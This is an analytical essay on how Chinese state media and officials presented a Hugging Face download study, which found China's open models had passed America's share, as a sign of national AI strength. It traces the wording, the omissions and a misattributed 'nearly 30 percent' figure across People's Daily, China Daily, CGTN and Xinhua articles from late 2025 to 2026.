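# Chinese state media on China's lead in open-source AI downloads, early 2026

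## Open models, Hugging Face and the Chinese state press

In January 2026 the People's Daily, the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, published *From open source to global solutions* by Wei Kai, who heads AI research at an institute under China's industry ministry. Wei (2026) wrote that Chinese open-source large language models had accounted for 17.1 percent of global downloads over the past year, and that China's share had passed America's for the first time. Wei described this as "a strategic advancement in the overall strength of China's AI industry".

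The 17.1 percent figure comes from *Economies of Open Intelligence* by Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), a study of downloads from the model-sharing website Hugging Face. It put American developers' share at 15.8 percent for the same period, August 2024 to August 2025. Wei, not the study, inferred the strength of a whole industry from a share of downloads. Whether that inference is sound depends mostly on what a download is. Who wrote the sentence and where it appeared determine how authoritative it is as an official statement.

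### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

A trained language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model produces useful output, and they encode whatever the model has learned about language or facts. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without involving its maker. They can also train it further on their own data (fine-tuning) or compress it to run on cheaper machines (quantization), then put the altered copy online for others to use.

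An open-weight model is one whose maker publishes its weights. Developers in one country can easily adapt a model from another. In November 2025, the American company Deep Cogito released a fine-tuned version of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* (2026) described it as the leading American open-weight model.

The maker of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers, and users send in text over the internet and get an answer back, often for a fee. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude work this way. A closed model can have hundreds of millions of users and still never appear in a download ranking, because nobody downloads it. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate by other researchers that closed models account for 80 percent of AI model usage and 95 percent of revenue.

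"Open source" is formally a stricter term. It comes from software, where publishing the source code lets other people inspect a program and rebuild it. People who have only a model's weights can run and modify it, but they cannot see what went into it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition, therefore also asks AI developers for "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data. By this test, the open models that people download have become less open. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3 percent of downloads in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025, the first year in which models that were merely open-weight overtook them. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and pass on the file but does not reveal what data trained it.

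The Chinese press generally writes "open source" when it means open-weight. People's Daily had printed Wei's article, and its later piece *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) says that in AI the term "primarily refers to 'open weights'". The strict sense is also known in China. An April policy briefing, *Open-Source Large Model DeepSeek Achieves Three "Firsts"* (2025), lists the Open Source Initiative's requirements as complete code, public parameters and transparent training data. Loose usage is common outside China too, and Hugging Face's own article refers to China's "open source community" throughout, so the term alone is poor evidence of spin.

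### Hugging Face and its download counts

Hugging Face is an American company that runs a website where developers upload AI models and anyone can browse, "like" and download them. Its model hub began in 2019 as a way to distribute versions of Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, two early language models. It now holds more than two million models for text, images, speech and video, and Longpre and colleagues call it the primary global platform for sharing open-weight models. Chinese companies use it too. By Hugging Face's count, the search company Baidu went from no releases there in 2024 to over a hundred in 2025.

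Hugging Face's download numbers became a measure of adoption largely because the alternatives are worse. Open-weight models are free to download, so there are no sales to count, and developers can't see how a model is used once it is on someone else's machine. Longpre and colleagues considered one other source, OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models and publishes how much text each one handles. They rejected it because its user base and choice of models are limited and its figures lean towards models that are hard to reach elsewhere. Hugging Face publishes every model's downloads for the past 30 days, and its internal logs go back to June 2020.

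The researchers had access to those logs, which is the study's main strength. Wei described the paper as a joint report by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Hugging Face, though four of its nine authors list Hugging Face as their affiliation and one lists MIT. They covered 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, and applied filters meant to remove traffic with no real user behind it.

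Download counts are weak evidence of how much a model is used. A hospital network might download a model once and run it for thousands of staff, while a hobbyist might download the same file and never open it, and an automated script might download it every night. China's lead is 1.3 percentage points (17.1% to 15.8%), and Longpre and colleagues concede that download figures are "at best proxies for real usage" and suit broad trends better than precise numbers.

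### Who speaks for whom

*China*, a survey by the research project State Media Monitor, which classifies state-run outlets around the world, covers 17 active Chinese media organisations. It found none with an independent governing board, a charter protecting its editors or an outside body overseeing it. All ultimately answer to the Communist Party, though they do so by different routes and have different jobs.

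The People's Daily belongs directly to the party. The Central Committee, the body of senior officials that formally leads the party between congresses, made the paper its organ in 1949, and State Media Monitor's *People's Daily* profile calls it "the authoritative statement of Party position rather than an outlet reporting on it". The People's Daily group also supplies training data to the AI industry it covers. Since 2023 it has been building a "mainstream values corpus", and by June 2026 the corpus held more than 96 million texts and major Chinese model developers were using it. The group also publishes the Global Times, a nationalist tabloid with more latitude than the parent paper. Qiushi is the party's journal of theory, where leaders and officials set out doctrine at length.

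China Daily is the national English-language newspaper. It is also under the Central Committee, which manages it through the party's propaganda arm, the Central Publicity Department. State Media Monitor's *China Daily* (2026) profile says the paper exists to present China's positions to foreign audiences and states this purpose openly.

Xinhua, the national news agency, formally ranks as a ministry under the State Council, China's cabinet. When the central government announces something, Xinhua's wording is the official text, and its wire reaches more than 8,200 news organisations in 15 languages. In its 2026 budget document, the agency reminds staff that they are Party people before they are Xinhua people, according to State Media Monitor's *Xinhua* profile. CGTN, the international television network, belongs to China Media Group, which is also formally a State Council body. State Media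 Monitor's *China Media Group* profile reports that the Central Publicity Department leads the group in practice, and that the group's president is also a deputy head of that department.

Foreign regulators have come to similar conclusions. In 2021 Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, refused to let a CGTN company take over the network's UK licence, on the ground that the Communist Party controls the company's parent. In 2020 the US State Department's *Designation of Additional Chinese Media Entities as Foreign Missions* put the American operations of the People's Daily and the Global Times in the same legal class as embassies. The department had already done the same with Xinhua, CGTN and China Daily's distributor.

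Wei instead works for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute. China's submission to the International Telecommunication Union, ITU (2025), describes CAICT as "directly under" the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The American think tank New America, in *Profile* (2018), says CAICT has "significant regulatory roles" in addition to its research, and DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018) mentions its advice on technical standards and trials. CAICT also produces many of the statistics on China's AI industry, including the estimates of its size that Wei quotes. An expert there knows the field well, but works for an arm of the ministry responsible for the industry's growth and has little reason to play down favorable figures.

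### Signed articles, pen names and news reports

Only some of what a party newspaper prints speaks for the party. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) quotes Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, as saying that the authority of a comment depends on "the place of the issuer in the institutional hierarchy". An editorial in the People's Daily ranks very high, since it represents the paper and therefore the Central Committee. Miller put the Global Times near the bottom because it is a commercial product that does not speak for its parent.

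Pen-name commentaries fall in between. The People's Daily regularly runs them under invented names that pun on the office behind them. "Zhong Sheng", used for foreign affairs, sounds like "voice of China". According to China Media Project, "Zhong Caiwen", the byline on eight upbeat articles about the economy in October 2025, is a joint product of the party's propaganda department and its top economic commission. Analysts disagree over how authoritative these commentaries are. Michael Swaine, a China specialist then at the Carnegie Endowment, first called the Zhong Sheng pieces "quasi-authoritative" but later classed them as a prominent kind of non-authoritative source. Gitter and Fang, in *The Chinese Communist Party's Use of Homophonous Pen Names*, concluded that such pieces do represent the views of the body behind them but rank below the paper's premium commentary.

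Wei's article is a guest article signed by a real person, which carries less authority than commentary that a committee has written or approved. Because the People's Daily is tightly controlled, it is significant that its editors found the claim fit to print. But publication does not commit the Central Committee to the view that 17.1 percent of downloads amounts to national strength.

A news report's authority comes from whoever it quotes, so a short Xinhua item quoting a minister outranks a long essay by a research director. Repetition adds very little, because ten Chinese outlets with the same figure may all have taken it from one source. SCCEI's *Speaking with One Voice*, a Stanford research summary, describes work that matched more than 1,000 leaked propaganda directives against 11 million articles from 46 local newspapers. The aim was to trace "scripted propaganda", which is copy from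 Xinhua and similar government sources that the authorities order many papers to run.

### Framing

Presenting a download share as a sign of national strength is what communication scholars call framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines framing as picking out certain parts of a situation and making them stand out in a text to promote a particular understanding of it. In Entman's account, a frame can define a problem by establishing what is going on and what is at stake, name its causes, morally judge those responsible and the results, and recommend what should follow. Many frames do only some of these.

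Entman's example is American foreign news during the Cold War. Reporters would present a civil war abroad as the problem, name communist rebels as its cause, judge the rebels guilty of atheistic aggression, and recommend American support for the other side. Every fact in such a story could be accurate, because the frame lay in which facts the story emphasized and which it left out. Entman thought the omissions could matter as much as the inclusions. Identifying a frame in a text does not show that the text is false or that readers accepted the frame.

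*Framing of female medical personnel during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of Chinese official media, calls this definition of framing the most cited in the field. Longpre and colleagues end their paper with a note headed "Framing", which says that they did not mean "to reinforce nationalistic narratives".

### Chronology

- January 2025: DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, releases R1, an open-weight model built for step-by-step reasoning. It soon becomes the most liked model in Hugging Face's history.
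- 26 February 2025: Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, is already using Hugging Face as a witness. Yu (2025), in *Open Source Propels Global AI Innovation*, quotes the platform's co-founder Clément Delangue on R1's popularity there.
- By October 2025: the State Council has issued its opinions on "AI+", the policy of building AI into industry, services and administration, which the Bank of China research paper *AI-Enabled Industrial Development in China and the United States* by Xu (2025) summarises.
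- November 2025: Longpre and colleagues publish the 17.1 and 15.8 percent figures.
- January 2026: the People's Daily runs Wei's article. An English version carries the date 19 January, one day before Hugging Face publishes its own look back at the year since R1.
- 5 March 2026: Li Lecheng, the minister in charge of MIIT, says during the annual session of the national legislature that Chinese open-source models rank first in the world in downloads, as reported in Xinhua's *China's AI ecosystem leads global adoption, powers innovation drive* (2026).

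## What the People's Daily said in January 2026

Wei's article is well under a thousand words long in English. Wei opens the argument with the 17.1 percent download share, which appears only in the first paragraph. Most of the rest is about Chinese AI products used in other countries, and the article ends with China's role in writing international rules for AI.

The English version is on a China Daily website, credited to the People's Daily and last updated on 19 January 2026. Its photo file names contain timestamps from 17 January, so editors were probably assembling the English page by then. Neither date shows when the Chinese text was printed.

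### The wording

The article's central phrase, "a strategic advancement in the overall strength of China's AI industry", is slightly odd English and resembles a sentence of Xi Jinping's. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi credited the party leadership with a leap in China's AI (综合实力整体性、系统性跃升). Tracking People's Daily's *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (2026), an issue of a newsletter that translates the paper, renders this as "a comprehensive and systematic leap forward in China's overall AI strength". The first four characters, 综合实力, are a stock official term for "overall strength".

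Wei's phrase uses the same noun as Xi's and describes a similar move upward. China Daily (2026), also on 19 January, quoted Wei as calling the download figure "a systemic upgrade", which is even closer to Xi's wording. But "strategic" has no counterpart in Xi's sentence. Wei probably had the formula in mind, though we can't tell from the English translations alone which Chinese words they translate.

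If so, the judgement came before the evidence. Xi had announced the leap in overall strength seven months before the MIT–Hugging Face study appeared, and Wei then used the study's figure as foreign support for it. The judgement may still be right, but the order suggests that Wei was illustrating an established official view rather than drawing a conclusion from the data.

### The argument in order

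Wei links the download share to national strength with the word "reflecting", saying that the first lead over the United States reflects the advancement. A lead in downloads could also reflect generous licences, or the decision of most large American companies to keep their best models closed. Wei does not consider these explanations and turns next to the size of the industry.

CAICT estimates that China's AI industry passed 900 billion yuan (about $129 billion) in 2024, up 24 percent from 2023. It also estimates that China had more than 5,300 AI companies by September 2025, 15 percent of the global total, which implies roughly 35,000 worldwide. Wei does not explain which firms count as AI companies or which sales count as AI, and both totals depend heavily on those definitions.

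Other official publications date the same figures differently. Analysts at CCID, another institute under MIIT, wrote in China Electronics News on 13 January that the "core" AI industry had passed 900 billion yuan by September 2025, citing the ministry. In March, *China's generative AI users top 600 mln* (People's Daily Online, 2026) put the core industry above 1.2 trillion yuan for 2025. At Wei's growth rate, 900 billion yuan would become about 1.1 trillion a year later, so Wei's date of 2024 for the 900 billion is probably the better one. The industry is evidently large and growing quickly, but it is harder to tell from these numbers whether it has risen relative to other countries, because the 15 percent is the only international comparison and Wei gives no earlier value for it.

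Wei then says that, "on this basis", the nature of China's influence abroad is changing. According to Wei, China had led mainly by contributing open-source models and is now spreading practical applications. Its products are also changing, from single-purpose apps to packages that combine algorithms, platforms and software for a particular industry. These two shifts are the article's main argument. The phrase "on this basis" implies that they follow from the earlier figures, but neither the download share nor the size of the domestic industry shows what Chinese companies sell abroad.

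Wei presents the trend as a Chinese achievement, but Wei's colleagues described much the same trend that month as a global one. In the foreword to *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025年)* (2026), CAICT's annual report on the AI industry, they wrote that global AI was moving from "having ability" to "being useful" and from single points to systems, and that open-source ecosystems were a key force in spreading the technology.

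Wei then turns to policy, writing that the transformation is "closely linked to the in-depth implementation" of AI+. "Driven by both supportive policies and market demand", Wei adds, Chinese companies have learned through long practice to fit AI into particular settings. The transformation here is the move toward applications, not the download lead, which appears three paragraphs earlier. "Closely linked" is also a weaker claim than "caused by", and Wei gives the market part of the credit. Wei never writes that AI+ produced the 17.1 percent, but readers could easily come away believing that it did, because the first-ever lead, the booming industry and the government initiative all appear within four short paragraphs.

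The examples from abroad follow. Chinese companies first went overseas with internet applications, in Wei's telling, and are now moving into city administration, energy, transport and manufacturing:

- In Saudi Arabia's NEOM development and the United Arab Emirates' Smart Dubai programme, they are helping to build systems for managing resources and urban security.
- In Vietnam and Thailand, electronics and car-parts factories use their cameras to inspect products and their software to predict when machines will fail.
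- In southern Europe and Latin America, Chinese drones with AI vision help prevent forest fires and inspect power lines, cutting response times "from hours to minutes".
- In Africa and South Asia, farmers with small plots diagnose crop pests and diseases on their phones.

Three photographs show a Chinese drone on a glacier-preservation mission in Peru, a Thai classroom with an "intelligent teaching system" and a Chinese MRI scanner in a hospital in Málaga.

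None of the examples mentions an open model. The article names only two Chinese companies, the drone maker DJI and the medical scanner maker United Imaging Healthcare, and both appear only in photo captions. Several of the examples are mainly hardware with some computer vision, which a company could sell without ever having released a language model. Even if the examples are accurate, the article doesn't show that China's lead in open models led to these applications abroad.

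Wei's last argument is about governance, and it lists "active participation in global governance frameworks" among China's advantages. As evidence, Wei cites a resolution on building AI capacity that China proposed and the UN General Assembly adopted at its 78th session, and treats the adoption as international recognition of China's approach. That session ended in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released R1, so the later surge in downloads of Chinese models played no part in the resolution, and Wei doesn't claim it did. The article closes by promising "Chinese insights" on rule-making and risk, and cooperation with other countries toward an orderly cyberspace.

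### The strongest case for the official reading

Wei doesn't explain how free models would bring in foreign customers. An explanation is easy to supply, and some of the best support for it comes from people with no wish to flatter the Chinese government.

A mid-sized bank in Jakarta might want an AI assistant for its staff, but its board may refuse to send customer records to a Chinese company's servers. The bank could instead download a Chinese model and run it on its own machines, which would keep the records in-house. It would also avoid paying to train a model from scratch. After a year, its engineers would know the model well and have written tools around it, and the board would be less worried that the model is Chinese. When the bank later needed something it couldn't build itself, the company behind the model would have an advantage over its competitors.

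The People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), published that November, is a much fuller statement of the official case than Wei's and includes several parts of this argument. Its reporter, Gu Yekai, makes the same points about cost and privacy, and adds that open weights give developing countries cheap access to advanced capabilities. Gu also argues that companies that give away weights can still earn money by running models for customers in the cloud, offering platforms for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and fine-tuning models.

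Gu's best foreign example is SEA-LION v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages that Singapore's national AI programme released in late 2025. Its developers built it on Qwen, the open model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, partly because Qwen already covered 119 languages. This is good evidence of trust, because Singapore's government is wealthy and could have used any American product for this national project.

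In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Luong (2026) argued that low prices and published weights have sped up the adoption of Chinese AI abroad. Wide adoption leads to improvements, which bring in more users. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen models on Hugging Face, the largest such family on the site. Luong regards this as a way for China to reinforce its industrial dominance, a conclusion at least as strong as Wei's.

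The step to governance also has outside support. *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), an analysis by the British think tank Chatham House, argued in August that the international spread of Qwen helps China's bid to lead the drafting of AI rules through WAICO, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Countries whose engineers work with Chinese models every day have a practical reason to join a Chinese-led process.

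A defender of Wei could also emphasise the word "reflecting" and argue that downloads are a sign of capacities that are hard to observe directly. Continually releasing free models that developers abroad want to use takes skilled researchers, a great deal of computing power and companies rich enough to forgo licence fees, so a country badly short of any of these would struggle to come first. The sign would also be fairly credible, since researchers outside the Chinese government measured the downloads.

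The argument is weakest where it assumes that free models lead to sales. Users trust open weights because they don't need the maker, but that also leaves them free never to buy anything from it. SEA-LION, a Singaporean product built on a Chinese model, shows that free models build skills and goodwill, but it isn't a Chinese application sold abroad. The defence depends on customers who started with a free Chinese model and then bought Chinese services because of it, and Wei gives no examples. The drones and scanners aren't evidence of this, because their buyers may never have heard of Qwen. Wei came a little closer in an interview with China Daily later in January, describing companies that export "models, platforms and increasingly entire industrial solutions", but that list doesn't show that one export leads to another.

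### Entman's four functions

In Entman's scheme, a frame defines a problem, names its causes, passes moral judgement and recommends a remedy. The scheme needs some adjustment to fit the article, because Wei describes a success. In Wei's account, Chinese AI has moved up a stage, and Chinese technology is the answer to problems that other people face. Wei describes remote communities that wait hours for help with a fire, farmers who can't identify a crop disease, and poorer countries on the wrong side of an "intelligence divide".

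Wei names AI+, supportive policy, market demand and the long practice of Chinese firms as causes. Wei does not mention that companies decided to publish their weights, that developers abroad found the models good and cheap, or that many American competitors kept theirs closed, all of which are needed to explain the download share. A government can take at least some credit for the causes Wei does name.

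Wei makes moral judgements throughout the text, nearly all of them praise. Chinese applications are said to "elevate quality of life" and bring "inclusive technological benefits", and China's diplomacy to be "people-centered" and fair. Wei blames no one, unlike the Cold War reporters Entman described, who blamed communist rebels. Wei mentions the United States once, as the country China has overtaken, and does not discuss chip export controls or American motives. This is strikingly mild for a Chinese party newspaper writing about technology in 2026, and it suits a text whose English version is meant for foreign readers, some of whom may be potential customers.

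Wei's remedy is for Chinese companies to go deeper into "global innovation networks" and for China to contribute more to the rules. A lead in downloads is a reason for developers to look at Chinese models, but it doesn't show that the Chinese state should have a larger say in how the world governs AI. Wei makes it part of the case for that, although he never argues for the connection directly.

### What Wei left out

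Wei's most obvious omission is the American share, which was 15.8 percent. Wei writes that China has passed the United States but not that the lead is 1.3 percentage points, which is a poor fit for "strategic advancement". The two shares add up to less than a third of the total, and Wei does not say what made up the rest.

"Over the past year" is also imprecise. The study's year ended in August 2025, about five months before the article, and the researchers counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. The "global downloads" were from Hugging Face alone, which Wei never mentions.

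Wei also doesn't mention Alibaba's Qwen family or DeepSeek. In *China wins the open model race*, a report on the same study, the German technology site The Decoder singled them out as the models driving China's numbers. Leaving them out makes the success of a few firms' models read as the success of an industry of 5,300 companies. This omission probably supports the claim about overall strength more than the missing American figure does, because a reader who knew that two model families stood out would ask how the other companies were doing.

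All of this was public in China. On 28 November 2025 Huanqiu, the Chinese-language website of the Global Times, reported the study in a short item, citing the Financial Times. Huanqiu gave both countries' shares, specified that the count was of new models, and named Google, Meta and OpenAI as the American competition. The English-language China Daily also printed the 15.8 percent figure on the day Wei's English text appeared. Censorship is therefore a poor explanation for the omissions. Wei had little space and most of the article was about something else, so ordinary compression could account for all of them. Still, each one makes the lead look larger or more national than it was, and Entman's point about omissions holds whether or not anyone intended them.

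### Other People's Daily items, January to March 2026

Three other items from the newspaper and its website in these months have themes similar to Wei's, but only Wei's bases its argument on the download share.

The earliest article, People's Daily (2026), appeared on the science page on 5 January and takes up Xi's New Year praise for Chinese innovation. It says that innovation in China is moving from breakthroughs at single points to making the whole system more capable, the same idea that Wei applied to AI two weeks later. Its evidence is much broader than AI, and includes China's first entry into the top ten of the World Intellectual Property Organization's innovation index, in 2025, and the rise in its research and development spending from 1.03 trillion yuan in 2012 to 3.63 trillion in 2024. The article also credits China's huge home market with giving companies a place to refine their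 products, which is close to what Wei meant by "long-term practice".

The second item appeared online on 4 March and contains almost no argument. People's Daily Online reported that China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, more than double the number a year earlier, and over 6,000 AI companies. It credited the field's progress to the party leadership's "top-level design", in language close to Xi's, and did not mention downloads.

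The third, on the theory page of 11 March, is the most substantial. In it, Miao Wei, a former head of MIIT who now sits on the standing committee of China's top political advisory body, assesses the state of Chinese AI. Miao makes bolder claims about open source than Wei Kai does, writing that China has "achieved catch-up and surpassing through the open-source approach" and that American companies have limited the reach of their technology by closing their models. As support, Miao cites Chinese companies' leading places in global rankings of open-source models and the thriving community of developers around them.

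Miao is also far more candid about weaknesses. American companies such as Nvidia still control the upstream end of the industry, especially advanced chips and development tools. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $650 billion in 2026, while leading Chinese AI companies had each spent around 100 billion yuan (some $14 billion) in 2025. China had built more than 43,000 "intelligent factories", but Miao concedes that most rely on automated equipment and industrial software and make only shallow use of AI. According to Tracking People's Daily, Miao quotes Xi's sentence about the leap in overall strength and, later, his instruction to "squarely face the gaps". Wei's article echoes only the first.

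Within two months, the party's own newspaper printed a more balanced assessment than Wei's, by an author with much more standing. That counts against reading Wei's article as a settled line that nobody could qualify, or as part of a campaign. Four items in three months of a daily newspaper, only one of them based on the download figure, are weak evidence of coordination, though a complete search of the paper's archive might turn up more.

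On 2 June, the People's Daily discussed open source in He Yin, its pen-name commentary column on international affairs. The headline translates as "The road of open source leads to innovation and shared gains". The paper wrote that the world now saw in Chinese AI a country committed to openness and to using the technology for good.

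## How the figure spread through state media and official speeches

Chinese state media got the 17.1 percent figure largely through the British newspaper the Financial Times. On 26 November 2025 the paper published Melissa Heikkilä's article on the MIT–Hugging Face study, with a subheading about "Beijing-backed technology" gaining ground while American giants kept to closed models. OODA Loop's *China leapfrogs US in global market for 'open' AI models* reproduces the opening, in which Heikkilä wrote that China had overtaken the United States in the market for open models and gained "a crucial edge" over how the world uses AI. She put the shares at 17 percent for new Chinese models and 15.8 percent for American developers. The Russian state news agency TASS published a summary the same day, *China surpasses US in market for open-source AI models*, and credited the newspaper in its headline.

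CGTN's *China overtakes U.S. in global open-source AI model market* followed on 27 November. It did not mention the Financial Times, but its first sentence has almost the same structure, with China overtaking the United States and "gaining a significant advantage". CGTN probably worked from the newspaper and took the more precise figure, 17.1 percent, from another source. It also omitted the word "new", and so presented the result as a share of all global downloads over the past year.

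CGTN added remarks by Ni Guangnan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who had told a developers' conference in Beijing that China was "the world's largest provider of open-source large models". Ni said this on 21 November, five days before the Financial Times article, so the claim that China ranked first was already circulating, and the study gave CGTN foreign evidence for it.

Ni also cited an American report that 80 percent of American AI startups use Chinese open models. The number probably goes back to Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Chen and He wrote in China Electronics News in August 2026 that Casado had put the share at possibly 80 percent among Silicon Valley AI startups seeking funding. If Casado was Ni's source, his rough estimate for startups seeking funding had become a statistic about all American AI startups.

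Huanqiu's short item of 28 November stayed closer to the original. It even included the contrast with the "closed" strategy of most large American technology companies, which explains a good part of the numbers. Its one change was to attribute the models to Chinese "research teams", a description that suits a national science programme better than Alibaba. Neither Huanqiu nor CGTN repeated "Beijing-backed", which in a British newspaper hints that the state is behind a commercial rival. Within two months, however, China Daily gave a government policy much of the credit.

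An American university, an American company and a British newspaper were persuasive sources to cite for a Chinese success, particularly for CGTN's foreign audience, but all of these reports are based on a single study.

### Four versions in China Daily

China Daily printed the figure in four articles between January and March 2026. Cheng Yu wrote three of them: *AI prowess redefining business niches* (2026), *China's AI push finds footprint worldwide* (2026) and *'AI milk tea' a taste of new smart economy* (2026). Jiang Chenglong wrote the other, *China leads global AI development with its open-weight models* (2026).

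| Date and reporter | American share | Period given | "Nearly 30 percent" for two models | Wei Kai's comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January, Cheng | 15.8% | "over the past year" | yes, for "last year" | "a systemic upgrade" |
| 23 January, Cheng | left out | "over the past year" | no | the spread abroad reflects "AI Plus" |
| 10 March, Jiang | 15.8% | August 2024 to August 2025 | no | none |
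| 12 March, Cheng | 15.8% | "over the past year" | yes, for "this year" | "a systemic upgrade" |

None of the four specifies that the models were new. Cheng also narrowed "AI models" to "large language models", as Wei did in the People's Daily. That is a mistake, because Longpre and colleagues counted every kind of model on Hugging Face, including image, speech and video models. Among the most popular models, text generators accounted for only about a fifth of downloads in 2025. Cheng's sentence is otherwise almost identical to Wei's, and it came out a week before the English version of Wei's article. Wei or Wei's institute may well have supplied the wording for both.

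The idea that Chinese AI has risen as a system comes from a quotation in the 12 January article about Chinese startups going abroad. Wei told China Daily that the download data reflected "a systemic upgrade in China's overall AI capabilities" and added, "This is not a single breakthrough." Wei attributed the upgrade to sustained investment, open ecosystems and the ability to deploy models in real settings on a large scale. China Daily's site for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led body, reposted the text on 19 January, the same day as Wei's own article.

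The quotation is a bigger claim than "strategic advancement". An industry can make a strategic advance in one area, but a systemic upgrade means that chips, data, models and applications have improved together. Downloads measure only the popularity of the models. Wei's explanation is a reasonable list of things that help a country produce good open models, but a country could have all of them and still lag badly in another area, such as chips.

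Eleven days later, Cheng left out the American share, the 30 percent and the systemic upgrade, and added government policy. The article opened with programmers in Nairobi building an app to recognise crop disease. Wei said the shift toward Chinese models in Africa reflected the deep rollout of "AI Plus", and Cheng wrote that the initiative "sits at the center of this expansion". Wei had been more careful in the People's Daily, calling the move toward applications "closely linked" to the policy. The download figure now came near the end of the article, as one of several signs of success.

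Cheng also gave two very different sizes for China's AI industry. On 12 January, Cheng cited the consultancy CCID's figure of 398.5 billion yuan for 2025, and on 23 January, the CAICT estimate that Wei had used, 900 billion yuan for 2024. The two bodies must be counting different things, but Cheng did not explain either total.

Jiang's version is the most accurate because it gives both shares and the exact period, and names DeepSeek and Qwen as the source of most Chinese downloads. The figures seem out of place in the article, which is mostly an interview with Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud computing business. Wang argued that it was too simplistic to treat AI as a race between China and the United States, and that what mattered was which country contributed more to the world.

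Two days after that, Cheng used the January passage again, with Wei's quotation unchanged. By then, the "past year" in the passage had ended more than six months earlier. These differences are some evidence against a central script. An order to run approved copy tends to produce the same text everywhere, but one newspaper gave the American share, dropped it and brought it back within two months. Ordinary copying and reuse would explain those changes better.

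### Where the "nearly 30 percent" came from

In the articles of 12 January and 12 March, Cheng wrote that models such as DeepSeek's V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 together accounted for nearly 30 percent of global use of open-source language models, and attributed the figure to the MIT–Hugging Face report.

The report contains no such number. Longpre and colleagues measured downloads and found that V3 accounted for 1.0 percent of them among recent models. DeepSeek as a company had 9.6 percent. They mention Kimi K2 only as an example of how large models have become, and give no download share for it.

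The number comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz of more than 100 trillion tokens, the units of text that models read and write. *State of AI* reports that Chinese open models' share of weekly tokens on OpenRouter was as low as 1.2 percent in late 2024 and reached "nearly 30%" in some weeks of 2025. The share averaged about 13 percent over the whole year. The preceding paragraph of the study lists V3 and Kimi K2 among releases that coincided with jumps in the use of open models.

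Cheng therefore cites the wrong source and also changes what the number means in three ways. The original figure is the share of everything on OpenRouter, closed models included, held by all Chinese open models at a peak that lasted some weeks. Cheng presents it as the share of open models alone held by two Chinese models over the year. The misattribution is particularly unfortunate because Longpre and colleagues had looked at OpenRouter's data and decided not to use them.

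The mistake was probably accidental. Shah (2025) reported the OpenRouter study for the Pakistani broadcaster ARY News on 10 December, in *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. Shah's opening gives the 30 percent figure without the qualifier "some weeks", and names V3 and Kimi K2, as well as Qwen, as models behind the growth. The 13 percent average comes further down. A reporter with a summary like this and another of the MIT–Hugging Face study could easily have merged them. If Cheng first drafted the passage in December and later went back to that draft, that would also explain why the January article has "last year" and the March one has "this year".

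The error doesn't necessarily overstate China's share, either. According to Aubakirova and colleagues, DeepSeek's models handled 14.37 trillion tokens in the year to November 2025 and Moonshot's handled 0.92 trillion. The ten largest developers of open models handled about 33.8 trillion, so the two companies accounted for roughly 45 percent of that total. V3 was only one of DeepSeek's models, so 30 percent for V3 and Kimi K2 together might be roughly right for open models on OpenRouter, but only by accident, and Kimi K2 would account for very little of it.

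Wei didn't use the number in the People's Daily, and the paper's later articles on open source, in June and November, don't include it either. The number seems to have appeared mostly in China Daily.

### The legislative session of March 2026

Li Lecheng, the minister who heads MIIT, repeated the claim on 5 March during the annual session of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. He said that Chinese companies' open-source models ranked first in the world in downloads. According to Xinhua, he added that the models had lowered the barriers to using AI and made it cheaper.

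Li's statement carries more official weight than Wei's article but is much vaguer. Xinhua's report of it gives no percentage, period, platform or source, so a reader can't tell whether Li meant the MIT–Hugging Face study or a newer count. The statement isn't independent support for Wei either, since Wei's institute belongs to Li's ministry. Xinhua followed the claim with usage data from OpenRouter. CGTN (2026) had already used OpenRouter data in a headline on 28 February, when Chinese models passed American ones there.

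The government work report, which sets out the cabinet's plans for the year, went to the legislature on the same day. Jiang quotes the draft as promising support for open-source AI communities and "a vibrant open-source ecosystem". Xinhua's account of the report focuses on "AI Plus", with plans for faster adoption of AI agents and large-scale commercial use in key sectors. These are policy commitments, and the line Jiang quotes does not mention China's ranking. The People's Daily later noted that the country's new five-year plan also includes "advancing the development of open-source systems".

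By March open source was explicitly part of government policy, but that is weak evidence that policy had produced the lead, because the download figures end in August 2025, more than six months before the work report. Li's remarks suggest a different use for the lead, in debates about how AI should be governed. Li pledged that China would help make AI a global "public good" and work with other countries on rules for it, which is close to the argument at the end of Wei's article.

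### Ten billion downloads

While China Daily was still printing 17.1 percent, a Xinhua feature put cumulative worldwide downloads of Chinese open-source models at more than 10 billion. The feature, *中国AI发展趋势前瞻* (2026), discusses the outlook for Chinese AI and ran in a Guiyang newspaper on 28 January. It includes the number in its opening list of achievements from 2025. Xinhua credited MIIT with some of the other data but gave no source for this number.

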